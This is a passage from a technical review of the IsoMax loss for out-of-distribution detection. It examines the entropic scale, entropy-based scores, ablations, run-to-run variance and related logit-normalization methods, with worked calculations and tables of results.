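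Without the scale, the logits are 0 for the right class and −1 for each of the other nine, and their exponentials are 1 and 0.368. The right class gets a probability of 0.23 and each of the others gets 0.085. The entropy is 2.23 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. Removing the scale doesn't change the features, the prototypes or the predicted label.

With a smaller scale, the network would have had to move the prototypes further away. The table shows, for three scales, how much farther the other prototypes must be than the right one to give a training loss of 0.0004, and the output after the scale is removed.

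| Entropic scale in training | Gap in distance needed | Probability of the right class at inference | Entropy at inference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 2.23 |

A network trained at scale 10 could still reach a gap of 10, but the gradient that widens the gap becomes very small long before then. The gradient of the loss with respect to the distance to the right prototype is E(1 − p_k), where p_k is the training probability of the right class. At a gap of 1, this is 0.77 for a scale of 1 but only 0.004 for a scale of 10, so the gradient is almost 200 times larger when training at scale 1.

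### What entropy measures when the logits are small

Removing the scale leaves logits that differ very little, and in that range entropy has a simple meaning. The formula of Mattei and Loureiro gives the slope of the entropy as the inverse temperature β rises: −β times the variance of the logits, with each class weighted by its current probability. At β = 0 the distribution is flat and the entropy is log N. Adding up the slope from 0 to 1 gives

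$$H = \log N - \int_0^1 \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(z)\,d\beta$$

If the logits are small, the probabilities stay close to 1/N all the way, and the variance stays close to the ordinary variance of the N logits. The integral of β from 0 to 1 is one half, so

$$H \approx \log N - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

In the worked example, the logits are one 0 and nine −1s. Their variance is 0.09, and the approximation gives 2.26 nats instead of the exact 2.23. The estimate is slightly high because the weighted variance doubles, from 0.09 to 0.18, as the right class gains probability.

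The logits are negative distances, so the entropic score of an IsoMax network approximately ranks inputs by how much their distances to the prototypes vary. An input near one prototype and far from the rest has a large variance and looks familiar, while one about equally far from all of them looks unfamiliar, whether that distance is short or long. The 98% figure from the thesis suggests that real networks can be in this range, since for ten classes it corresponds to an average variance of about 0.09, the same as in the example, though the figure comes from a network after only one pass through the data.

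For small logits, the largest softmax probability is about (1 + z_max − z̄)/N, where z̄ is the average of the N logits, so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes nearly the same quantity as a score, called LogitGap, which is the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. The score relies on the observation that logits are more peaked for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The paper also proves that LogitGap detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the largest softmax probability once the temperature exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of classes, and explains that softmax compresses differences that the raw logits preserve.

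Removing the scale also changes which inputs look familiar. Suppose the prototypes for car and truck are 0.2 apart and every other pair is 1 apart. A clear picture of a cat lies on its own prototype, as in the worked example. A partly hidden vehicle lies midway between car and truck, 0.1 from each and 0.995 from the other eight. With the scale of 10, the vehicle has an entropy of 0.70 nats and the cat 0.0045, so the vehicle looks far less familiar. Without the scale, the entropies are 2.217 and 2.229, so the vehicle looks slightly more familiar. This is an improvement for OOD detection, because the vehicle belongs to a known class. The scaled output depends mostly on how the distances to the nearest prototypes compare, while the unscaled output depends on the distances to all ten.

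Macêdo and colleagues' findings fit this reading. In their networks trained with IsoMax, an unfamiliar picture is about as far from every prototype as a familiar picture is from its own. The familiar picture is farther from the other prototypes, and its entropy is still high but slightly lower than the unfamiliar picture's.

### The ablation on house numbers

Macêdo and colleagues tested the effect of the entropic scale by training DenseNets on SVHN with the ordinary loss and with IsoMax at scales of 1, 3 and 10. They scored every network by entropy and used CIFAR10, TinyImageNet and LSUN as out-of-distribution data.

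| Training | Inference | Mean entropy of the output | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | Unchanged | Very low | Lowest |
| IsoMax, scale 1 | Unchanged | Low | Better on all three datasets |
| IsoMax, scale 3 | Scale removed | Medium | Better again |
| IsoMax, scale 10 | Scale removed | Close to the maximum | Best |
| IsoMax, scale 10 | Scale left in | As low as with ordinary training | The gain from the scale disappears |
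| IsoMax, scale 1 | Temperature set to 0.1 or 10 | Lower or higher than at temperature 1 | Worse than scale 10 with the scale removed |

From the first row to the fourth, the TNR at 95% TPR rose from 83.7% to 94.1% on CIFAR10 and from 90.1% to 97.2% on TinyImageNet. Classification accuracy was about the same throughout. Part of the gain doesn't depend on the scale at all, because distance-based logits improved detection even at a scale of 1, where entropy barely rose. The test covers one kind of network and one fairly easy training set, on which the ordinary network already did well. (A wider sweep over datasets and networks puts the point where gains level off at about the same scale.)

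In the last row of the table, training at scale 1 and dividing by a temperature of 10 gave worse detection than training at scale 10 and removing the scale, even though the two methods seem equivalent. For example, a network trained at scale 1 might reach a gap of 10 between the right prototype and the others. A temperature of 10 shrinks this gap to 1 and gives exactly the probabilities of the worked example, with an entropy of 2.23 nats.

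The scale is applied while the network learns its weights, whereas changing the temperature afterward leaves them unchanged. Multiplying a distance by 10 is the same as making the features and prototypes ten times larger, so in principle a network trained at scale 1 could learn a magnified copy of the scale-10 solution. A temperature of 10 would then turn one into the other, and detection would be identical. Detection differed, so training must have arrived at different features. Possible causes are that the scale makes the gradients with respect to the distances ten times larger at the same probabilities, that the features start out at a given size, and that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) discourages magnified solutions. The ablation doesn't separate these causes.

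### The maximum-entropy argument

Macêdo and colleagues justify IsoMax with the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes formulated in 1957. Under this principle, one chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits what one knows, because any other would include assumptions that the evidence doesn't support. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth. Cross-entropy training, they argue, violates the principle because it produces distributions with almost no entropy. They argue that removing the scale follows the principle by raising the entropy nearly to its maximum without changing the predicted classes, so detection should improve.

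Macêdo and colleagues require only that the maximum-entropy distribution keep the predictions correct. This condition is very weak, because raising the temperature of any trained network brings its entropy arbitrarily close to the maximum without changing a single prediction. On this reading, the maximum-entropy principle gives no reason to prefer the entropic scale to raising the temperature of an ordinary network. The condition also ignores the network's known accuracy. Their DenseNet classifies about 95% of CIFAR10 test pictures correctly, and a maximum-entropy distribution that took this into account would give the predicted class a probability of about 95% on average, far more than the 23% in the worked example.

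The low probabilities are deliberate. Macêdo and colleagues say they don't aim for calibrated probabilities, which match how often the classifier is right. They also question what calibration would mean when nobody knows how often unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Macêdo calls the probabilities underestimated and, where realistic ones matter, fits a temperature on validation data after training, which takes a few seconds. Because temperature can change how entropy ranks inputs, a system that needs both detection and realistic probabilities would do best to compute the detection score from the uncalibrated output and report the calibrated probabilities.

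High entropy results from the entropic scale, which lets the loss get close to zero while the distances are still similar. Training never computes or explicitly maximizes entropy, and Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't claim the output has the highest possible entropy. They use the maximum-entropy principle as a motivation.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that higher entropy improves detection. In the ablation, the two rose together across scales of 1, 3 and 10. But the temperature test produced high entropy with worse detection, and label smoothing probably did too. Label smoothing changes the training target so that the correct class gets slightly less than all the probability and the others share the remainder. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. At a scale of 10, a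 network meets these targets with a gap in distance of only 0.45. The entropy after removing the scale is then 2.29 nats, even closer to the maximum than before, so label smoothing should improve detection if higher entropy is what helps.

Macêdo and colleagues tried it. They also tried center loss, an extra penalty that pulls features towards the center of their class. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR in percent, averaged over three unfamiliar datasets, with entropy as the score:

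| Network | Training data | IsoMax | IsoMax with label smoothing | IsoMax with center loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR10 | 84.1 | 60.3 | 87.1 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR100 | 45.1 | 33.0 | 43.7 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 95.9 | 93.5 | 95.9 |
| ResNet | CIFAR10 | 78.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 |
| ResNet | CIFAR100 | 41.8 | 33.4 | 48.2 |
| ResNet | SVHN | 92.4 | 86.4 | 82.2 |

Label smoothing made IsoMax worse in all six cases, by 23.8 points for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR10, even though the researchers used unfamiliar data to choose the amount of smoothing (0.1 or 0.01), which should have favored smoothing. On ordinarily trained networks, label smoothing raised the TNR in four of the six cases. The researchers didn't report the entropy of the smoothed IsoMax networks, so the figure of 2.29 nats is only a calculated prediction.

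Average entropy doesn't determine how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, because detection depends on the order of the scores. If the entropy of familiar and unfamiliar inputs rises together, the order may stay the same or get worse. Wang and Xiao (2026) show in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* how a new score changes the AUROC. Leaving ties aside, the change is the share of all pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input that the new score corrects, minus the share that it newly gets wrong. They also prove that any deterministic change to the score that reverses the order of even one pair lowers the AUROC for some choice of familiar and unfamiliar data.

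They experimented with moving the features of trained networks towards the regions of the known classes. One such rule improved the AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the benchmarks they transferred it to. Center loss acts during training instead, but its results with IsoMax were also mixed, with three gains, two losses and one tie. The principle of maximum entropy is therefore better seen as the idea that led to IsoMax than as an explanation of its results. The variance of the distances comes closer to explaining them, because it at least describes a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

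### Other ways to control the scale of the logits

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) put a scale into the loss for detection before IsoMax did. Its logits are based on the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for each class. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for confident predictions, so the method multiplies it by a scale. A small extra block of the network computes the scale, which needs no tuning on out-of-distribution data. Classification accuracy drops slightly, and the paper suggests classifying with a second, ordinary network.

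Macêdo and colleagues combined their fixed scale with cosine logits and with ordinary logits. In both cases, accuracy fell and out-of-distribution detection was poor or fluctuated. They point out that neither combination lets the class vectors start at zero. Training with a scale and then removing it may therefore not work with other kinds of last layer.

Logit normalization, which *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* introduced in 2022, removes the incentive to lengthen the logit vector altogether. During training it divides the logits z by their own length and by a fixed temperature τ:

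$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

Doubling every logit now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. Unlike the entropic scale, which is the same for every picture, this divisor varies between pictures. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the divisor as a temperature that adapts to each input.

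They also measured calibration without the divisor at inference. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 with logit normalization, it was 4.1% with the divisor and 58.7% without it. An ordinarily trained network had an error of 3.3%. Removing a training scale at inference therefore generally worsens calibration, whether or not the principle of maximum entropy inspired the scale.

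Ding and colleagues found two side effects of logit normalization. The features vary along only a few directions, and they shrink towards the origin, where unfamiliar inputs tend to lie even after ordinary training. Their extended version replaces the length of the logit vector with the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. The table compares the losses by AUROC in percent on near and far OOD data, with the maximum probability as the score:

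| Training data | Cross-entropy, near / far | Logit normalization, near / far | Extended version, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 92.3 / 96.7 | 92.9 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 79.7 / 84.5 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.6 / 91.5 | 76.9 / 93.2 |

Controlling the scale improved detection of far OOD data in every case. For near OOD data, the gain was clear only on CIFAR10, and on CIFAR100 both logit normalization and its extended version did worse than cross-entropy. After 100 passes through the data, logit normalization was less accurate than cross-entropy by 0.8 points on CIFAR10 and 0.9 on CIFAR100. After 200 passes, the extended version's accuracy was within about a tenth of a point of cross-entropy's on both datasets.

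Macêdo notes that short feature vectors, which lie near the origin, tend to produce high entropy in an IsoMax network, and considers this an unjustified bias that later versions of the loss should remove. But if unfamiliar inputs do tend to have shorter feature vectors, this bias may partly explain why the entropic score works.

As with the entropic scale, it matters whether normalization is applied during training or afterwards. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), which applies a similar normalization to already trained networks, stresses that the two techniques behave differently and shows that its method is closely related to temperature scaling.

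The most detailed recent analysis of the scale, *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2025), is hard to reconcile with IsoMax. IsoMax's entropic scale of 10 amounts to training at a low temperature, while *Unpacking Softmax* trained networks at a high one, and detection improved in both cases. *Unpacking Softmax* used NECO, a detector based on the geometry of the features. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 and tested on CIFAR100, the AUROC rose from 77.8% to 87.5%. With the two datasets swapped, it rose from 63.7% to 77.0%. A large vision transformer that already did well gained much less.

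Their explanation is that at a high temperature the initial output is nearly flat, so the network has to enlarge its logits a lot before the loss can fall. The quickest way to do this is for successive layers to align along a few shared directions. These directions come to dominate, and the trained network's logits vary along fewer independent directions (72 instead of 99 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR100). The compressed network is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but its last layers provide worse features for classifying an unfamiliar dataset.

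Masarczyk and colleagues used ordinary logits and a feature-based score, whereas IsoMax uses distances and entropy, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do rule out a simple rule that a larger training scale always improves detection. Ding and colleagues treat the loss of independent directions as a defect because several other scores work badly on such features, but whether compression helps seems to depend on the score. Like the temperature test on SVHN, both studies show that the training scale changes the features a network learns, and that adjusting the trained network's output can't reproduce this effect.

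## How sensitive results are to the scale, across datasets and architectures

On images of house numbers, detection improved as Macêdo and colleagues raised the entropic scale to 10. They then used the same value for other datasets and networks. A developer with different data needs to know whether 10 will work there too, because trying another value means retraining the network, and judging the result requires out-of-distribution data that the developer may not have. Macêdo defends a fixed value most fully in the doctoral thesis, claiming that detection improves with the scale and levels off near 10 for every dataset and network tested, with classification accuracy unchanged.

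### The sweep

Macêdo trained DenseNets and ResNet-34s on SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, changing only the scale between runs for each combination of network and training data. With entropy as the out-of-distribution score, each network's AUROC was averaged over all the unfamiliar datasets. In all six combinations, this average was roughly stable from a scale of 10 upward. Macêdo plots the results as curves and discusses scales of 1, 3 and 10 individually in the text, but says only that larger scales brought no further gains.

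Accuracy described as "unchanged" may still differ slightly from that of ordinary training. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, count accuracy as preserved if it is never more than one percent lower.

Average AUROC can look stable while detection at a practical threshold changes a lot. Macêdo and Ludermir trained the same DenseNet on CIFAR10 five times at a scale of 10 and tested it on SVHN. The standard deviation was 1.0 point for AUROC but 9.0 points for TNR at 95% TPR. An AUROC curve that is flat to within a point could therefore come with changes of several points in TNR. Averaging over datasets could obscure further differences, since a larger scale might improve detection of one kind of out-of-distribution image and worsen it for another. The sweep tested networks trained on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100 against SVHN and resized images from TinyImageNet and LSUN,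 but left out the hard test of CIFAR10 against CIFAR100.

The value of 10 came from experiments. An early version of the method, described in *Distinction Maximization Loss* (Macêdo, 2019), allowed one function of the distance in training and another at inference. The plain distance worked well at inference, but detection was good only if training used a different function. After trying several functions, Macêdo settled on multiplying the distance by a constant, the scale. Users of the method need no unfamiliar data to set the scale, but Macêdo used CIFAR100 as unfamiliar data when choosing it, then left CIFAR100 out of the final tests' unfamiliar data. Later papers justify 10 by the experiment on house numbers.

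### Learning the scale instead

A network can also learn the scale along with its other weights. Macêdo tried this and found that it did not change detection considerably. This makes sense, because a network with a larger scale can reach the same loss with smaller distances.

Giving each class its own scale had much larger effects. In *Neural Networks Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo and Ludermir (2020) argued that one fixed scale might not suit every dataset. They also suspected that images from harder classes lie farther from their prototypes, so their higher entropy makes them look unfamiliar. They gave every class a learnable scale, starting at 10, and a learnable offset, starting at zero, and removed both before computing the entropy.

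Compared with a fixed scale of 10, the TNR at 95% TPR rose in 11 of 18 comparisons and fell in 7. It rose from 23.9% to 59.2% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR100 and tested on SVHN, and fell from 45.5% to 40.1% for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR100 and tested on LSUN. The code was deterministic, so each figure amounts to a single training run, and chance could account for many of these differences. Later papers went back to a single fixed scale.

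### Why the number of classes matters so little

Macêdo speculates that a scale of 10 works for any number of classes because the scale is inside an exponential, while the maximum entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Macêdo argues that, for a distance d, e⁻ᵈ and e⁻³ᵈ are still noticeable, but e⁻¹⁰ᵈ and e⁻²⁰ᵈ are both too small to matter. This argument treats d as fixed, but the network adjusts its distances during training, so a better test is how large they have to become.

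Suppose that a training picture is at some distance from the right prototype and farther from each of the other N − 1 prototypes by the same gap g. With entropic scale E, the training loss ε depends only on the gap:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-Eg}\right)$$

Solving for the gap gives

$$g = \frac{1}{E}\,\ln\frac{N-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

The number of classes is inside the logarithm, while the scale divides the whole expression. Doubling the scale halves the gap, but multiplying the number of classes by ten adds only about 0.23 at a scale of 10. The table gives the gap for a training loss of 0.01, and the entropy that results when the picture lies exactly on its prototype. (The entropy would be the same at any other distance with the same gap.)

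| Classes | Gap at scale 10 | Scale that would give a gap of 0.68 | Entropy after removing a scale of 3 | Entropy after removing a scale of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 10 | 76% of maximum | 98.7% of maximum |
| 100 | 0.92 | 13.5 | 92% of maximum | 99.8% of maximum |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 17 | 98% of maximum | 99.98% of maximum |

The calculation supports Macêdo's view that the number of classes matters little, but it gives no particular reason to choose a scale of 10. With more classes, a somewhat larger scale is needed to keep the gap small, but a smaller one is enough to bring the entropy close to its maximum. For 1,000 classes, a scale of 3 already does the latter.

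The approximation for small logits offers a better explanation of why detection levels off than near-maximal entropy, which doesn't guarantee good detection. Under this approximation, entropy ranks inputs by the variance of their distances to the prototypes. If doubling the scale only makes the network halve all its distances, every variance falls to a quarter and the ranking stays the same. At a scale of 3 with ten classes, the gap is still 2.3, too large for the approximation, so a higher scale can still change the ranking. The scale can also change the features a network learns, so the plateau needs experimental support.

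The formula leaves out several features of real networks:

- Similar classes tend to have closer prototypes, so the nearest few can dominate the loss. If only one rival matters, the gap is 0.46 for any number of classes.
- With more classes, equal spacing eventually becomes impossible. A space with 512 dimensions, the number of features in a standard ResNet-34, has room for at most 513 points that are all the same distance apart.
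- A loss of 0.01 is plausible on CIFAR, where these networks classify nearly every training picture correctly, but training on ImageNet usually ends with a much higher loss. At a loss of 1, the gap for 1,000 classes is only 0.64.
- The formula describes training pictures, while detection also depends on where unfamiliar pictures land.

The number of classes matters more when distances are limited. In IsoMax+, their 2021 version of the loss, Macêdo and Ludermir gave all features and prototypes a length of one, so no distance could exceed 2. Ten evenly spread prototypes are then 1.49 apart, and a thousand are 1.41 apart. If each picture sits on its own prototype, a loss of 0.01 requires a scale of at least 4.6 with ten classes and 8.1 with a thousand. A fixed scale of 10 would still be enough, but with less margin. They removed the limit by multiplying every distance by a learnable number,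 the distance scale. The entropic scale is still 10, but the total multiplier during training is 10 times the learned distance scale.

The sweep covered only datasets with 10 or 100 classes. Results for 20 and 200 classes are available only at a scale of 10. In their journal paper, Macêdo and colleagues left ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for future work.

### Different networks at a scale of 10

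Even if 10 is the best scale for every network, detection can still be much better on one network than on another. With CIFAR100 as the training data, the average TNR at 95% TPR across three unfamiliar datasets was 41.8% for a ResNet-34 (Macêdo's thesis) and 22.1% for a ResNet-110 (Macêdo and Ludermir's 2021 paper). The training procedure might have differed between the two sources, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because a DenseNet had similar averages in both, 45.1% and 46.5%.

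The two ResNets did about equally badly on house numbers, rejecting 20.2% and 20.8% of them, but they differed on the resized images. The ResNet-34 rejected 50.6% of TinyImageNet and 54.9% of LSUN, while the ResNet-110 rejected about 23% of each. The deeper network was also less accurate, at 74.1% against 77.4%. Depth is a poor guide to capacity here, since Macêdo and Ludermir describe their ResNet-34 as overparametrized and their ResNet-110 as correctly sized.

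Macêdo also trained three networks on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger pictures than CIFAR. A DenseNet rejected 64.4% of house numbers, while a ResNet-34 and a WideResNet both rejected about 89%. All three did much worse on CIFAR10 pictures, rejecting 38.9%, 51.9% and 56.0%. The fixed scale beat ordinary training with the maximum probability score in every case, by 13 to 70 points.

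The fixed scale also worked on text. Macêdo trained small recurrent networks on newsgroup posts with 20 topics and on the TREC dataset. The unfamiliar texts were film reviews, image descriptions and restaurant reviews. Across the six tests, the TNR at 95% TPR ranged from 37.4% to 58.0%, and was always higher than with ordinary training and the maximum probability score. The experiments used only a scale of 10, so they support it as a usable default for text but can't show whether another value would do better.

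Macêdo and colleagues also varied the number of training images per class while keeping the scale at 10. IsoMax's accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, and it detected unfamiliar images better at almost every training set size.

### Different training runs at a scale of 10

Two networks with the same design, training data and scale can also give different results, because training is partly random. Estimates of this variation differ widely. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and tested on SVHN, the thesis reports a TNR at 95% TPR of 77.1 ± 0.3%, and Macêdo and Ludermir's 2021 paper reports 78.6 ± 9.0% (both are the mean and standard deviation of five runs). The means are close, but the paper's standard deviation is 30 times the thesis's.

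The table compares these two sources with the 2020 paper, which has no standard deviations. All figures are TNR (%) at 95% TPR, for IsoMax with the entropic score and a fixed scale of 10.

| Network, training data → unfamiliar data | 2020 paper | Thesis | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR10 → SVHN | 66.0 | 77.1 ± 0.3 | 78.6 ± 9.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR10 → TinyImageNet | 77.7 | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 83.9 ± 3.6 |
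| DenseNet, CIFAR10 → LSUN | 87.6 | 94.6 ± 0.2 | 90.3 ± 1.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 → SVHN | 23.9 | 23.6 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 3.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 → LSUN | 54.3 | 63.1 ± 0.6 | 60.6 ± 6.6 |
| ResNet-34, SVHN → LSUN | 32.1 | 90.9 ± 0.4 | – |

The small standard deviations in the thesis probably understate how much separately trained networks differ. For ordinary training, Macêdo's 2019 paper lists 36 TNRs without standard deviations, from 18 comparisons that were each scored with both the maximum probability and entropy. The thesis's five-run averages for the same 36 cases are all within 0.1 points of the 2019 figures. Yet in the 2021 paper, the ordinary DenseNet's result on SVHN had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. With that much variation, 36 matches this close would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The repeated runs may have reused the same trained networks or the same random seeds.

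Macêdo and colleagues' journal paper and the thesis also report different standard deviations for the text experiments. For the newsgroup data, they are 0.2 to 0.4 points of AUROC in the paper and 0.9 to 2.8 in the thesis.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because two results for the same network, data and scale differ by almost 60 points. The ResNet-34 trained on house numbers rejected 90.9% of LSUN in the thesis but only 32.1% in the 2020 paper, less than half the 67.2% that Macêdo and Ludermir got from ordinary training with the maximum probability score. Either chance or some change in the implementation caused the difference. The network in the 2020 paper still classified 96.4% of house numbers correctly, against 96.5% with ordinary training, so a developer who checked only the accuracy would not have noticed that the detector had failed.

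If the larger standard deviations are right, small differences between methods could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each method and a standard deviation of 9 points, two averages must differ by about 13 points to be significant at the 5% level, compared with less than half a point if the standard deviation is 0.3. With a standard deviation of 9, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 300 runs of each method.

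The main effect of IsoMax passes this test. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and tested on SVHN, the 2021 paper reports an average TNR of 40.4% for ordinary training, 38 points below IsoMax. The difference between the ResNet-34 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR100 is also large enough. Between scales of 10 and 15, however, a difference of less than about 1.5 points of AUROC would not be significant, given a standard deviation of 1 point and five runs at each scale. The sweep can therefore show that detection levels off around a scale of 10, but not exactly where.

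Some combinations are less noisy. For the DenseNet trained on house numbers, the 2021 standard deviations were between 0.9 and 1.7 points of TNR. The large standard deviations came mostly from networks trained on the two CIFAR datasets.

### Evidence from other groups

The evidence for a scale of 10 comes almost entirely from Macêdo and coauthors. Macêdo compares the entropic scale to standard optimizer settings such as a momentum of 0.9, which researchers rarely tune because it works well almost everywhere, but many independent groups have tested momentum on many kinds of network. No other group appears to have published a sweep of the entropic scale or tested it on vision transformers or full-size ImageNet images, although a short search could have missed such work.

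In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection for Retail Time-Series Data Using Entropic Methods*, Nguyen Thi, Vu Minh and Nguyen-Trong (2025) applied IsoMax+ to shop sales in Vietnam. They added up about 1.2 million transactions from 2024 into monthly revenue for each product in each province, which gave 33,680 sequences of 12 months. They turned each sequence into a spectrogram, an image of how strongly different frequencies are present over time, and used these to train EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network.

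Nguyen Thi and colleagues' study doesn't test whether 10 is a good scale. They describe a single learnable scale and squared distances, whereas the original IsoMax+ has a fixed entropic scale and plain distances. They also trained with label smoothing, which made detection worse in all six of Macêdo and colleagues' tests with IsoMax.

Their unfamiliar data came from the same sales records. They labeled a sequence out-of-distribution if revenue more than doubled from one month to the next or was unusually volatile over the year. They then sorted the images into two labeled folders and reported precision and recall for both classes. This suggests the network learned from labeled examples of both kinds, although they write in the abstract that the method needs no labeled out-of-distribution data. A network trained that way is an ordinary two-class classifier, and its results are weak evidence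 of how well entropy detects kinds of input absent from the training data.

The reported results also conflict. The AUROC for IsoMax+ is 0.797 in one place and 0.91 in the comparison with other methods, where the maximum probability score gets 0.80. If the lower figure is right, IsoMax+ did no better than that baseline. The F1 score for out-of-distribution sequences is 0.67 in one table and 0.88 in another. One test on a fifth of the data should have included over 2,000 out-of-distribution sequences, but its results cover only 71.

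A developer can check the scale without collecting outside data by leaving a few classes out of training and treating their images as out-of-distribution. Scales of 5, 10 and 20 would be enough to show whether detection has leveled off. Each scale would need several runs with different random seeds, and the TNR at the intended threshold would be more informative than the AUROC alone.

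## How much detection improves, and how much of that is due to entropy

IsoMax training with the entropic score changes both the training loss and the score used in the usual baseline. Comparing it with the baseline therefore gives the total improvement but doesn't show which change produced it. In their conference paper, Macêdo and colleagues tested all four combinations of training loss (ordinary or IsoMax) and score (maximum probability or entropy).

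### Dividing the gain

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR10, with house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar data, the TNR at 95% TPR was as follows, in percent:

| Training | Maximum probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| IsoMax | 64.5 | 77.0 |

The complete method gains 44.8 points over the baseline. Changing only the training gains 32.3 points, and changing only the score gains 1.0. The other 11.5 points appear only when both change. Entropy therefore accounts for 2% of the total gain if one changes the score before the training, and 28% if one changes it after.

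The next table averages the TNR over three unfamiliar datasets for each network and training set.

| Network | Training data | Ordinary, maximum probability | Ordinary, entropy | IsoMax, maximum probability | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR10 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR100 | 19.6 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 85.4 | 87.4 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
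| ResNet-34 | CIFAR10 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR100 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 34.3 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN | 65.5 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 92.5 |

Over all 18 comparisons, the complete method raises the TNR by about 26 points, and entropy accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of that. AUROC rises by 8.9 points, about one of which is due to entropy. Entropy adds roughly twice as much TNR on IsoMax networks (5.0 points) as on ordinary ones (2.6), which fits the idea that it needs outputs that are less confident. But training with IsoMax and keeping the maximum probability as the score gives most of the improvement.

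Macêdo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the larger part of the improvement to high-entropy outputs. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because IsoMax also replaces ordinary logits with distances, and in their ablation on house numbers, distances helped even when entropy stayed low. The result for IsoMax with maximum probability also comes only from the conference paper, since the journal paper repeated only the other three combinations.

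### Where entropy makes things worse

When IsoMax networks trained on CIFAR100 were tested on house numbers, using entropy instead of maximum probability as the score lowered the TNR from 27.5% to 23.4% for the DenseNet and from 22.5% to 20.2% for the ResNet-34. But the AUROC rose from 86.3% to 88.6% for the DenseNet and from 83.9% to 85.3% for the ResNet-34. With entropy as the score, the DenseNet had a slightly higher TNR after ordinary training (24.9%) than after IsoMax training.

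The two measures can move in opposite directions only if the ROC curves cross. Entropy separates most CIFAR100 pictures from house numbers better than the maximum probability does, but the few percent of CIFAR100 pictures that look least familiar have about as much entropy as most house numbers, so a threshold that accepts nearly all CIFAR100 pictures also accepts those house numbers. Entropy would do better at a stricter threshold. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, the best accuracy that any single threshold can reach rose from 79.9% to 83.7% for the DenseNet.

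### Text, and training with outliers

For the text network trained on the 20 Newsgroups dataset, Macêdo and colleagues' journal paper reports the FPR at 90% TPR, a stricter threshold than they used for images.

| Unfamiliar text | FPR, ordinary training and maximum probability | FPR, IsoMax and entropy | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 34.9 | 22.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
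| Image descriptions (Multi30K) | 47.2 | 44.5 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 39.3 | 26.1 | 82.5 | 88.2 |

The method improves detection on all three, though only slightly on image descriptions. These figures cover only the baseline and the complete method, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from the training and how much from the score.

How much IsoMax adds also depends on what else goes into training. Outlier exposure trains the network to give a flat output for a collection of unrelated pictures. With entropy as the score, it raised the average TNR of the ordinary CIFAR10 DenseNet from 53.3% to 93.8% and that of the IsoMax version from 84.1% to 94.7%, which shrank the advantage of IsoMax from 31 points to one. On CIFAR100, the extra pictures barely helped the ordinary DenseNet (22.3% to 23.0%) and made the IsoMax version worse (45.1% to 36.4%). IsoMax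 is therefore most useful to developers who have no suitable outliers or whose outliers don't help.

### IsoMax+ and the minimum distance score

Macêdo and Ludermir stopped using entropy in IsoMax+, their 2021 revision of the loss. It keeps the entropic scale of 10, but rescales features and prototypes to length one and multiplies every distance by a learned distance scale. The rescaling removes the bias against short feature vectors and a similar bias against classes with short prototypes. The prototypes now start at random values because a prototype at the origin has length zero and can't be rescaled.

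The new score is the distance from the features to the nearest prototype, with a minus sign so that higher still means more familiar:

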